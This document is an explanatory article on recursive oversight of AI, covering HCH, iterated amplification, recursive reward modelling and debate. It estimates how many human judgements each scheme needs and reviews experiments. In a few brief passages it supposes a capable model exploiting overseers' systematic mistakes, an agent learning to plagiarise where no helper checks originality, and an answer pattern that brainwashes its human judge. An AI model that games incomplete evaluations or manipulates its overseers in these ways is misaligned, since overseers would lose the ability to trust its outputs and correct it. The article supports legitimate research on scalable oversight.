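# How Much Human Judgement Recursive Oversight of AI Needs

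## What is recursive oversight, and where do people judge in it?

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too large or too specialised for a person to evaluate whole. Each method breaks the task into smaller tasks, and breaks those up in turn, until people can judge the pieces. Depending on the method, AI systems answer the pieces, help a person evaluate them, or argue about which piece is wrong. There can be billions of pieces, so it matters how many of them a person has to look at. A human judgement here means one person's answer to one question small enough for them to answer, such as which of two summaries is better.

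Developers need such methods because of how they train language models. People rate or compare a model's outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and the reward model then scores outputs in people's place while the language model learns. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers prefer ratings because people find it easier, faster and cheaper to evaluate an output than to write a good one. But some outputs are still hard to evaluate, such as the paper's example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would take a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted, so even one rating would cost too much. Yet a lawyer could quickly decide whether a few lines that somebody has pointed out contain a flaw.

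An AI's work can be hard to judge for reasons other than its length. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then choose to analyse the most surprising one, and an expert who read only the finished paper could easily miss this. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe even harder tasks as "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. No single person can understand enough of the situation to judge what an agent is doing, and waiting to see how the economy grows would make training very slow.

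Human overseers also make systematic mistakes, and Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* warns that a capable model could learn to exploit these mistakes. Splitting up a task makes judging easier and lets people oversee work too large for one person to take in, but it does not by itself stop them from misjudging a small piece.

### One multiplication as a task tree

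*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research non-profit that studied how to divide up reasoning, gives a small example in which a worker, H, is asked "What is 351 × 5019?" She may put subquestions to other workers, and a different person handles each one. She asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. She needs no help with the remaining 1 × 5019, so her last subquestion is the sum 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019. She gets back 1,761,669 and gives that as her answer.

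The question and its subquestions form a task tree, in which each question is a node. The three subquestions are leaves because nobody splits them further. The tree has two levels (L = 2), the top question and the leaves, and a branching factor of three (b = 3), because the top question splits into three. Four people gave one answer each, so answering the top question took four human judgements. If the person with 300 × 5019 had found it too hard, they could have asked one person for 3 × 5019 and another to multiply the result by 100. This would have added a third level under that node only. Real trees are lopsided in this way, so using a single value of b is a simplification that makes the counting easier.

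Nobody in this tree sees all of it. The person who adds up three numbers doesn't know that they come from a multiplication. H cannot tell whether 250,950 is right without redoing the work, so she has to rely on the answers she gets.

Arithmetic is an easy case for this method because the rule for combining the subanswers is exact and well known. Ought has harder questions in mind, such as how to invest $100,000 to do the most social good. For these, choosing the subquestions takes judgement, and so does weighing the answers. Christiano and colleagues say a human is needed at this point, because there is no outside measure of a good answer. The standard is only implicit in how a person combines the subanswers, which usually involves values as well as facts.

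### Where the person sits in each scheme

HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") takes the multiplication example to its limit. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed it as an idealisation in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, each of whom may consult further copies. Ought caps the number of calls to H at n, while HCH has no cap. A person judges at every node, first in deciding whether and how to split the question, then in combining the answers. Nobody can build the full version, because it would need endless copies and would have to freeze each person in time while the copies below them worked. It also fails if people pass their question on unchanged, since the chain then never ends and no one does any work. Researchers mostly use HCH to describe what a trained system ought to approximate. Hired workers could staff a finite tree, though the number of people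 needed soon becomes unmanageable.

In iterated amplification, a model takes the place of the copies. A person receives a question, writes a subquestion, gets the model's answer, and repeats this a fixed number of times before writing a final answer. The model starts out answering at random, so at first the person can settle only questions that need no help. The model learns to imitate those answers, which lets the person settle slightly harder questions with its help, and the cycle repeats. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering a question with access to the model M, and developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). A footnote adds that a human need not take part every time. Christiano and colleagues, for example, train a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how they would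 combine the answers, then use it to generate the main model's training examples. People therefore judge at a sample of nodes. Nobody lays out the whole tree, because each example covers one question and the subquestions directly below it.

Recursive reward modelling applies a similar idea to evaluation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of training an agent to write fantasy novels. To rate its work, a person would have to read each novel to the end. So developers first train helper agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar, track how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The person then uses the helpers' reports to rate the novel. Once trained, the novel-writing agent could help to evaluate work on an even harder task. Rating the novel is the top node of the tree, and the helpers' narrower jobs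 are the nodes below it. People give feedback at every level, but only on a sample of outputs, and reward models score the rest.

The result depends heavily on how the person divides up the evaluation. If no helper checks some aspect of the novel, the new agent may push that aspect in any direction. For example, an agent whose helpers checked plot, grammar and prose but not originality could learn to plagiarise. In Leike and colleagues' proposal, the narrower agent comes first and helps a person evaluate the more general one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hierarchy of reward models in which a higher-level model supervises each one. A reader might take this to mean the reverse, with the most capable system at the top checking the others.

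Debate needs the fewest people. In the version proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human decides who won. The tree here contains every point that either side could make, every reply to it, every reply to that reply, and so on. It is far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single path down it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one debater has written a large set of code changes and the other reviews them. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer attacks one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation.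 The reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code. They judge at only one end point of the tree, and the hope is that two strong opponents will have steered the argument to the one that matters.

### Whether debate belongs under the name

Writers disagree about whether debate is a form of recursive oversight. Anthropic counts it as one, along with task decomposition. Under Anthropic's definition, developers start with an imperfect training signal, such as human approval, use AI assistance to build a better one, and ideally repeat the process. Some researchers reserve the term for methods that build stronger oversight from weaker oversight, typically by having weaker models help supervise stronger ones. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling fit this definition, but debate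 does not obviously fit, since the two debaters can be equally strong and neither needs a weaker predecessor.

Related terms don't settle what "recursive oversight" means. "Scalable oversight" and "amplified oversight" are broader, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses both to mean using AI to extend the reach of human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "recursive debate" only for debates in which the debaters break the problem down as they go. They say that an earlier protocol, which requires a debater to write out the full argument in advance, does away with recursion entirely.

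The wide sense of "recursive oversight" is more useful for counting human judgements, so from here on the term includes debate, including the written-out kind. Irving and colleagues point out that debate and amplification are both recursive computations over trees. The two methods differ in how much of the tree a person has to visit, and a definition that left out debate would hide this difference.

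### Counts and minutes

People who say that a scheme needs little human judgement may mean different things. They may mean the per-answer count, which is the number of human judgements needed to settle one top-level question. This count is four for the multiplication, one for a single debate, and the number of nodes for any tree with a person at every node. Ought's cap on calls to H limits this count.

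Or they may mean the training count, which is the number of human judgements needed to train a model that then answers many questions without further judgements. Suppose a developer collects 20,000 judgements to train a model and then asks it a million questions. The training count is 20,000 and the per-answer count is zero, so on average the developer uses one judgement for every fifty answers. In iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, nearly all the human work falls under the training count. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the training count fits a realistic budget, since that depends on how well a reward model generalises from the outputs people rated.

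The two counts are easiest to confuse in debate. Each debate takes one judgement, but Irving and colleagues intend debates mainly for training, which involves a great many of them. After training, an agent can simply state its answer without a debate. They also note that human time is expensive and suggest that a reward model judge most of the debates. One judgement per debate could therefore mean a million human judgements in a run of a million debates, or a small fraction of that. People may also judge some answers after training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects people to remain involved in evaluating and monitoring AI systems, and every answer that a person spot-checks requires at least one more judgement.

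Neither count measures how long each judgement takes. Ought gives H 15 minutes per task, so the four judgements in the multiplication take at most an hour. A lawyer who reads the whole contract makes one judgement that could take weeks. Cutting the contract into pages requires many more judgements. It may still save time, but it may not if each reader has to learn the background from scratch.

Even the small example has a trade-off between the number of judgements and the minutes spent on each. If H's clock stops while other people work on her subquestions, she gets extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock and bring in a new worker after each subquestion, who continues from the last worker's notes. The top node then takes four workers instead of one, which raises the total from four judgements to seven without changing the tree.

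How much the judge has to read also varies between debates. In Irving and colleagues' protocol, the judge sees the question, both answers and every statement the debaters make, while in Li and colleagues' protocol, the judge evaluates only the last subclaim the debaters reach. Both count as one judgement. Theoretical work on debate leaves out how long a judgement takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers in a single step, so a proof that a debate needs few oracle queries doesn't show whether a person would need a minute or a day to answer each one.

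## How many judgements would a tree staffed only by people need?

Multiplying 351 by 5019 took four judgements because the tree had four nodes and a person sat at each one. The same count works for a tree of any size. Suppose each node takes one judgement and every task above the leaves splits into b subtasks. The top level has one node, the next has b, the one after that has b^2, and the last of the L levels has b^(L − 1). The per-answer count is therefore

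N = 1 + b + b^2 + … + b^(L − 1)

Multiplying both sides by b gives bN = b + b^2 + … + b^L. This has the same terms as N, except that it lacks the 1 at the start and has an extra b^L at the end. Subtracting N from bN leaves (b − 1)N = b^L − 1, so

N = (b^L − 1)/(b − 1)

For the multiplication, b = 3 and L = 2, so the count is (9 − 1)/2 = 4. When b = 1, the formula divides zero by zero, but the tree is then a single line of people and the count is L.

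| Branching factor | 3 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels | Share at the leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 31 | 1,023 | about 1/2 |
| 3 | 13 | 121 | 29,524 | about 2/3 |
| 5 | 31 | 781 | 2,441,406 | about 4/5 |
| 10 | 111 | 11,111 | 1,111,111,111 | about 9/10 |

The last column is the number of leaves, b^(L − 1), divided by N, which is very nearly (b − 1)/b in all but the smallest trees. With ten-way splits, about nine tenths of the work is at the leaves, so making the leaf questions quicker to answer saves far more work than making the top question easier.

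Adding a level multiplies the work by b, because the new tree is b copies of the old one with one more person on top. Widening the splits enlarges every level below the top, and the lower levels grow most. Doubling b doubles the number of people at the second level, quadruples it at the third and multiplies it by 512 at the tenth. If a tree has ten levels and ten-way splits, adding an eleventh level makes it ten times as large, but switching to twenty-way splits makes it about 485 times as large.

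This makes wide splits look worse than they are, because the wider tree also cuts the task into many more pieces. Ten-way splits produce 1,000 pieces with four levels and 1,111 judgements, while two-way splits need eleven levels and 2,047 judgements to produce 1,024. As long as every split produces at least two subtasks, the total stays below twice the number of leaves, even in a lopsided tree. The number of judgements therefore depends mostly on how finely people have to cut the task. With ten-way splits, though, each parent has to weigh ten answers in the time they would otherwise have for two.

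The formula also assumes that one person handles each node from start to finish. If a new worker takes over after each subquestion, as Ought prefers, each of the tree's N − 1 subquestions adds one judgement, for a total of 2N − 1. Ought also considers having the person write a simple program in advance to combine the answers. That keeps the count at N, but nobody looks at the answers before the program combines them.

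### A billion one-day jobs

In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reader called cousin_it said it was hard to have any intuition about HCH without limits on resources. He proposed a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and may put ten questions to the next level, and asked what the hardest problem it could solve would be.

A tree staffed only by people would take 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about 3 million person-years. The leaves account for a billion of those days, and the nine levels above them for about 111 million. If everyone asked their ten questions at once, the tree could finish in ten days, since each level adds one day. If each question depended on the answer to the one before, only one person could work at a time, and the answer would take about 3 million years.

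Christiano guessed that this tree was "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could use pointers, which let them pass on data without reading it. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it doubted this, since one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. He asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree.

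Even if Christiano's guess is right, the tree takes far more human work to do physics than a student with good textbooks, who can cover that ground in several years, or a few thousand days. The tree's advantage is that nobody has to work for more than a day, which matters if the aim is to train a model on what people do. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Christiano limited people to a day because developers couldn't collect enough examples if each one took a month.

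Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, takes the same doubt further. He imagines workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of it, and asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks using second derivatives. He chose this example because he knows of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method to someone without calculus well enough for them to use it. The workers could follow the steps of a computer program that invented it, but then none of them would understand what they were helping to build or be able to tell whether it would do good or harm.

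That is a problem for the count as well as for the tree. N measures the human work in a tree of a given size, but not how large a tree the question needs or whether a tree of any size could answer it. If a billion people blindly carry out a program, the tree contains a billion human judgements but hardly any oversight. In replies printed alongside Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano agreed that a tree can do no better than one person thinking for as long as they like. But he thought that even people with little time each would eventually reach good enough answers. In his view, they disagreed about how far people can break up thinking, and he hoped to settle this by experiment. Until someone does, we know this tree would take a billion person-days but can only guess what it could achieve.

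### Capping the calls

The crudest way to limit a human tree is to cap the number of calls to a human worker. Ought uses a cap of n calls, written f(x, n) for a task x. It wants a guarantee that for any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of work is enough. Uncapped HCH cannot offer that guarantee.

Capping the number of calls makes the workload predictable but allows little depth. With ten-way splits, a million calls cover six full levels (111,111 judgements) but not a seventh (1,111,111). Each further level requires a cap roughly ten times as large.

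A single cap for the whole tree also lets one branch use up every call. To prevent this, Ought gives each question its own budget, an idea it takes from an earlier implementation by Christiano. A person who asks a subquestion sets the maximum number of calls it may use. The answer comes back with the number it used, and the person subtracts only those from their own budget. Suppose H has 100 calls. She spends one on her own work and allots 40 to her first subquestion, which uses 12. She still has 87 for the rest. Budgets also stop the endless chains that are possible in HCH, because each person who passes on a question has at least one call fewer to give.

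The weakness of budgets is that H has to guess how hard a question is before anyone has tried it. If she allots too little, she gets a poor answer or none. The refund also works best when she asks her questions one at a time. If she asks all ten at once to save time, she has to divide the whole budget immediately, and leftovers from the easy questions come back too late to help the hard ones.

Asking subquestions one at a time also helps because an early answer may make later questions unnecessary. Ought suggests delaying each subtask until it is needed for the overall answer. This could greatly reduce the number of judgements, because questions can be skipped at every level. If people in the 10-by-10 tree each needed only five of their ten subquestions, the count would fall from 1.1 billion to about 2.4 million. The drawback is that people who could have started work at once have to wait.

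People also need an answer to return when the calls run out. Ought describes a version in which every question starts with the answer "I don't know" and stays open, so that later workers can gradually improve the answer. The tree can stop at any point and return its best answer so far. But whenever an answer changes, someone has to look again at the question above it. In a ten-level tree, one changed leaf could require nine more judgements, one at each level above it.

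Somebody also has to choose which question to work on next, but no worker in this scheme sees more than one. Ought's December *Progress update* (2018) suggests that in the long run the question-answering system should decide, by answering questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" In a tree staffed only by people, each of those questions would take at least one more human judgement, so scheduling every piece of work this way would at least double the count. A human tree would need a cruder rule, such as going through the open questions in turn.

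### Reusing answers

The formula counts every node separately, even when two nodes contain the same question. Vaniver, another commenter on Christiano's post, gives the example of a mathematician who splits a conjecture into lemmas, and those into further lemmas. People in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because they communicate only with the people directly above and below them.

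The remedy is to save each answer and check the saved answers before asking anyone. The number of judgements then depends on how many different questions the tree contains, which may be much smaller than N. Reusing an answer near the top saves the most because nobody has to answer the questions below it. At the fifth level of the 10-by-10 tree, one reused answer saves 111,111 judgements.

How often questions would repeat depends on the task and on how people phrase them. A simple store of answers recognises only exact matches, so "What is 50 × 5019?" and "What is 5019 times 50?" count as different questions. Ought suggests training software to recognise when two questions mean the same thing, but the software could be wrong. Reusing an answer also assumes that the right answer depends only on what the worker could see. If a saved answer is wrong, the mistake spreads to every branch that uses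 it.

According to its July *Progress update* (2018), Ought planned to put off extensive experiments until it had a web app that could automatically reuse people's earlier actions. It had built two prototype programs for working with question trees but had run only informal tests, each with a single user. By December it had such an app, called Affable, and one of its developers could check what the app had learned by reading it as computer code.

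### Passing on data unread

Some tasks fail before anyone can split them because the material is too long for the first person to read. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items. Its solution is a pointer, a label that stands for a piece of data. A worker who sees the question "What is #1 × #2?" might pass #1 to someone else without looking at it, or open #2 and find that it is 5019. With a book, the worker can open the first sentence and find a pointer to the next, so nobody has to read the whole text.

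Pointers reduce how much a worker has to read for each judgement. They don't reduce the number of judgements by themselves, and they may increase it, since someone still has to open any sentence that matters. The large saving comes from combining pointers with reuse, because a choice that a worker made without opening #1 can be reused whatever #1 contains.

To answer "What is the length of list #1?", a worker first asks whether the list is empty. If it is, she answers 0. If not, she asks for the list without its first item, asks for the length of that shorter list, and adds 1. Without reuse, a list of a million items would need more than a million workers, each removing one item and passing on the rest. With reuse, people work through the empty and non-empty cases once, and the store repeats their steps for lists of any length. A computer can do the additions.

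People lose the chance to notice things. A worker who passes on a contract as #1 without opening it will not spot an odd clause on its second page. If she opens it to check, she loses much of the benefit of reuse, because her next step may then depend on what she read and may not suit other contracts.

### A tree or a chain?

People could also work one after another. In the chain that Ought describes, each worker gets the original problem, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer, then improves the answer and hands it on. For three workers, Ought writes this as

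f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost H goes first and starts from nothing, with two calls remaining after hers. A chain of n people and a tree with n nodes both take n judgements, but they differ in how long they take and in what each person knows.

Suppose there are 1,111 workers with 15 minutes each. If they are arranged in a tree where each question splits into ten, they fill four levels and can finish in an hour, provided everyone asks their subquestions at once. If they work one after another in a chain, they need about 278 hours, or more than eleven days without a break. But everyone in the chain knows the overall problem and can change course based on everything done so far, while the person at the top of the tree may have to choose the split before anyone has looked at the details.

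A chain is limited by its notes, which cannot keep growing because each worker has to read them, do something useful and update them within 15 minutes. A tree can hold far more information in total because each worker reads only their own part. Its small, self-contained questions are also more likely to recur, so more work can be reused than in a chain, where the notes change at every step. A chain therefore suits work in which each step depends on the last, while a tree is better for work with separate parts. Ought's rule of bringing in a new worker after each subquestion combines the two by putting a short chain inside each node of a tree.

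Ought notes that, with pointers, either arrangement can in principle carry out any computation. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) works out what pointers add to HCH in theory, treating a person as an algorithm whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without pointers, people can exchange only messages short enough to read in that time. Hubinger proved that HCH can then solve any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and a follow-up post soon strengthened this result. With pointers, HCH can solve any problem that some computer program is certain to solve eventually.

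The proofs use a simple way of splitting questions. Each person carries out one step of a computer program and asks one subquestion, which is what the program will output if it continues from there. The tree therefore has a branching factor of one and needs about as many people as the program has steps. A program can run for a very long time on very little memory. For example, counting through every setting of 40 switches takes about a trillion steps, so it would need roughly a thousand times as many people as the 10-by-10 tree. Proofs like these show what a tree could compute with unlimited staff, but they give no reason to think anyone could afford that staff.

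### An ideal to approximate

Nobody was planning to staff a tree with a billion people. In July 2018, Ought was preparing its first multi-user experiments, with about five participants. Christiano calls HCH an "inaccessible ideal" and offers it as the best way he knows to say precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be. Because HCH serves as a definition, it can include unlimited copies of a person without anyone having to supply them.

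Cousin_it pointed out that more than one pattern of answers might fit the definition of HCH, including one in which HCH gives an answer that brainwashes the person into repeating it. Christiano agreed that this can happen if the chain of questions never ends, and said that ruling out a bad pattern would take extra work. A finite tree avoids the problem because the people at the leaves answer without consulting anyone.

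Christiano then defines versions that somebody could build. In one, a prediction algorithm replaces the copies, much as the model does in iterated amplification. He suspected that this version would probably be less capable than the algorithm it is built on. He was more hopeful about a version based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to give answers that a person will rate highly after consulting that same system.

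## How does training a model at each level cut the number of judgements?

The people in a human tree repeatedly answer small questions, split larger ones and combine the answers. In iterated amplification, a model learns this work from a sample of it, so nobody has to staff the tree.

The version that Christiano and colleagues built has one person and two models. H is the person, and X is the model that should end up answering hard questions by itself. H' ("H prime") is a second model that imitates H, but only in choosing subquestions and combining the answers. Four processes run side by side:

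1. The developers draw a question Q at random. H writes a subquestion Q1 and X answers it with A1. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, k, and then H gives a final answer A. The developers store the whole transcript (Q, Q1, A1, …, Qk, Ak, A).
2. H' trains on the transcripts, learning to predict what H would ask and what H would conclude.
3. The developers draw many more questions, and H' answers them with X's help.
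4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, learning to go straight from Q to A.

A person takes part only in the first process, while the third produces all the examples that X trains on. Christiano and colleagues expected H' to need far less data than X would need to learn a whole task from scratch, because H' only has to predict what H would ask about a hard question and what H would conclude from the replies, without having to answer the question itself.

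### One split at a time

One of the paper's test problems, wildcard search, shows how this avoids the tree. X gets a table that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. A question such as `0**1**` asks for the total of the entries that fit the pattern, where a star can be either digit. H asks for the total with the first star replaced by 0, then with it replaced by 1, and adds the two. A question with six stars splits into two with five, then four with four, and so on down to 64 single entries. A human tree would need 63 people for the splitting and adding, even if a computer looked up the entries.

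In training, H handles only the top split of each question. X answers at random at first, so H can reliably answer only one-star questions, by looking up two entries. Once X has learned to copy those answers, H can answer two-star questions, because each splits into two one-star questions that X can now answer. X then learns the two-star answers, and this continues up to six stars. For a six-star question, H still makes only one split and one addition, and the trained X replaces the other 62 people.

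In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) compare this to a recursive computer program. People supply answers to the easiest tasks (the base case) and examples of reducing a task to slightly easier ones (the recursive step). The number of model calls in a full tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but the method never requires anyone to run the full tree.

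The only available source of training examples is a person working with the current X, who does a little better than X alone. If X can learn six-star answers from examples, it could in principle learn from correct answers too, but no such examples exist because the method is for questions that nobody can answer or judge directly.

After training, X answers in one step and doesn't have to split the question the way H does. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. The disadvantage for oversight is that X gives its answer without any workings, whereas in a human tree, someone who doubts the top answer can read what each worker wrote.

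X may also be unable to do in one step what the tree does in thousands. Evans and colleagues point out that a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in a single step, even from correct answers, and that one call can't in general replace an exponentially large tree of calls. They still see some hope in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its network learned from searches through a game tree and plays very well, though not perfectly. They also suggest that a model could go back to splitting a question when its one-step answer is unreliable. This takes more computing but no more human judgements.

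### A rough count

As an illustration, suppose that H' needs m human judgements to learn the work at one level of the tree, and that m is the same at every level. The training count is then about

m × L

A human tree needs about b^(L − 1) judgements for each answer, or slightly more when the upper levels are included. An extra level adds m to the training count but multiplies the human tree by b. With ten-way splits and m = 10,000, the figures are:

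| Levels | Human tree, per answer | Training count | Answers needed before training is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 30,000 | 271 |
| 4 | 1,111 | 40,000 | 37 |
| 5 | 11,111 | 50,000 | 5 |
| 6 | 111,111 | 60,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,111,111,111 | 100,000 | 1 |

Training a model at each level isn't worthwhile for a shallow tree that people will use only a few times. With six levels, training takes fewer human judgements than having people answer even one question.

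The formula leaves out b, so it understates the work that wide splits require. For each ten-way split, H must write ten subquestions and read ten answers. If every subquestion counts as a separate judgement, as it does when Ought brings in a new worker each time, the ten-level figure rises from 100,000 to about 1 million.

m may also rise towards the top of the tree, where questions are broader and answers are harder to judge. If each level needed twice as many judgements as the one below, ten levels would take about 10 million, which is still about a hundredth of the number the human tree needs for one answer. In deep trees, training needs fewer judgements than the human tree as long as the number needed for each new level grows by a factor smaller than b.

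H also has to supply more transcripts because X changes during training. H' has to predict how H will respond to X's answers, which are nonsense at first and later mostly right. An H' trained only on early transcripts could predict how H copes with nonsense but not how H uses good answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore update H' throughout training, so H has to keep supplying transcripts. Early transcripts of hard questions are of little use, because X cannot yet help with them. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes a more efficient order, in which people first demonstrate the smallest tasks and move up a level once the model can do them.

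Developers also have to choose practice questions for X that include every kind of subquestion H or H' will ask, or X will never learn to answer the missing kinds. This was easy for the test problems, but for a real task, developers would have to work out what those subquestions are.

The formula also assumes that X is right about the level below. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, says the method crucially assumes that errors don't keep accumulating from one round to the next. Suppose that each answer depends on two answers from the level below, as in wildcard search, and that X is right 99% of the time at the lowest level. Even if X makes no new mistakes, its accuracy falls to 98% one level up, 96% two levels up and 53% six levels up. X therefore has to be almost perfect at each level before it is trained on the next, and that may take more human judgements than m allows for.

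### What the 2018 experiment measured

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five problems and counted the calls to H.

| Task | What X had to work out | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another | 6,000 |
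| Union find | The label that a point shares with every point connected to it | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The total of all table entries that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

For comparison, training X directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, roughly a thousand times the number of calls to H. Iterated amplification did almost as well, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. H' split nearly all the questions. For permutation powering, H' and X probably produced tens of millions of answers between them, while H was called 7,000 times.

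Training has a smaller advantage over a human tree when the tree is small, as in wildcard search. A six-star question takes 63 people, so 10,000 judgements would be enough for a human tree to answer about 160 such questions. Training saves judgements there mainly because X can be reused on an unlimited number of questions.

A call to H may also involve more than one judgement. Answering one question took between 3 and 10 calls to X and to H'. If each call in the table covers a whole question, a person in H's place would have made several judgements per call.

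The m × L formula doesn't apply to shortest path, the task that needed the most calls, because its tree has no bottom level and so L has no value. To find the first step from one point towards another, H asks X the same question. H then gets a second suggestion, either by asking again or by picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever is closer to the destination. People who consulted each other this way would never finish, because everyone would pass the question on. The method works in training because X always gives some answer, however bad, and each round can improve on it.

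The biggest limitation is that H was a short program the researchers wrote by hand. The program always splits a question the same way and never gets tired or misreads an answer. OpenAI said that a real person would introduce "complications" and that it hadn't tried using one yet. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks or whether a model could learn how they do it.

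The test problems are also unusually repetitive. As Evans and colleagues note, each one splits into smaller versions of itself, and the researchers trained a separate model for each problem. H' therefore had only a few rules to learn, and the same rules worked at every level. Christiano and colleagues' example of a realistic task, comparing two designs for a public transit system, is much less repetitive. The top question splits into usefulness, cost and risk. Cost splits into construction, maintenance, disruption and how to weigh present costs against future ones, and the last of these leads to interest rates and to how much people care about the future. Showing H' how to split a question about construction costs teaches it little about weighing the interests of different passengers. If every branch needs its own kind of splitting, m itself could grow as the tree does.

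Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls, but thought learning to split a task would still be much easier than learning to do it. They argue that splitting a task with X's help is strictly easier than solving it without that help. This seems right about a person's effort, but it doesn't follow that a model needs few examples. For example, most of the expertise in planning a transit system may be knowing what to ask.

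They also had reasons to be optimistic about real tasks. The split doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from a team of ten copies that does only 10% better than one copy. The copies can also work one after another, and unlike employees, they have no competing interests.

### Later tests on language models

These results are from 2018, when X was a small network trained from scratch. A year later, Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented the method and no published research that had applied it to tasks in ordinary language.

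*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023) is probably the closest later test. It used addition, with the model's own step-by-step reasoning in place of H. A program first gave the model examples with up to six digits. Some showed the answer directly, and others showed a single simplification, which adds the last digits and leaves a shorter sum. The model could then work out seven-digit sums by simplifying them, learn to answer those directly, and move on to eight digits. It completed 22 rounds without new outside data. By the end, it could add numbers of up to 29 digits in one step with at least 98% accuracy.

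Accuracy then fell, from 88% at 30 digits to 26% at 33 and zero from 35 onwards. Zhang and Parkes call the problem "error avalanching", because each version of the model is trained on the previous version's mistakes and adds its own. They got this far by filtering the training data. The model made five guesses at each sum, one after each round of simplification, and took the majority answer. It also solved each sum in both orders, a + b and b + a, and threw out the pair if the answers differed.

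The more than twenty extra levels needed no human judgements, because removing a digit works the same way in a 28-digit sum as in a 7-digit one. For tasks like this, m × L overstates the number of judgements, since developers collect m judgements only once. But each sum leads to just one shorter sum, so the branching factor is one, and a human tree would have needed only about one person per digit rather than exponentially many.

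*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* tested part of the loop by putting real people in H's place for one round. Participants answered exam questions and questions about long passages while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help. This supports the central assumption that a person with X can outperform X, though nobody then trained a new model on the better answers.

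*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) tests the same assumption without people. A model writes several short drafts, condenses them into a summary and uses the summary to write a better answer. Compared with a single long attempt, this improved results on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, by 11% and 9%. Training the model on this procedure added about 5% more. In *LADDER* (2025), a model trains itself without human annotation on simpler and simpler variants of problems it cannot solve, such as integrals. Mathematics suits these methods because a computer can check the answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues designed iterated amplification for tasks that have no such check.

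Language models can also take over much of H's own job. In *D-CORE* (2026), a model learns to split up tasks that involve software tools by training on its own examples, with no stronger model to teach it. Showing it reference solutions helped most, but again these would not exist for the hardest tasks. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) still uses people, but sparingly. Users build a chain of language model steps to answer questions about science, look for the step that fails, and split it further or give it more context. The number of judgements depends on how many failures people examine, and the improved chain can then run on any number of questions.

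This suggests that m could be much smaller today than Christiano and colleagues feared. They thought that imitating H on a realistic task might require a high-quality language model, and developers now have these anyway. But a model that can already split questions will do it in its own way unless people correct it. In iterated amplification, only H's way of splitting questions and combining the replies defines a good answer. If people leave that to the model to save judgements, they also let the model determine what counts as good. And according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which tasks people can usefully split is still an open question.

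### Training helpers to evaluate

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification. Each trained agent helps people rate the work of the next one, so people don't have to demonstrate any of the tasks.

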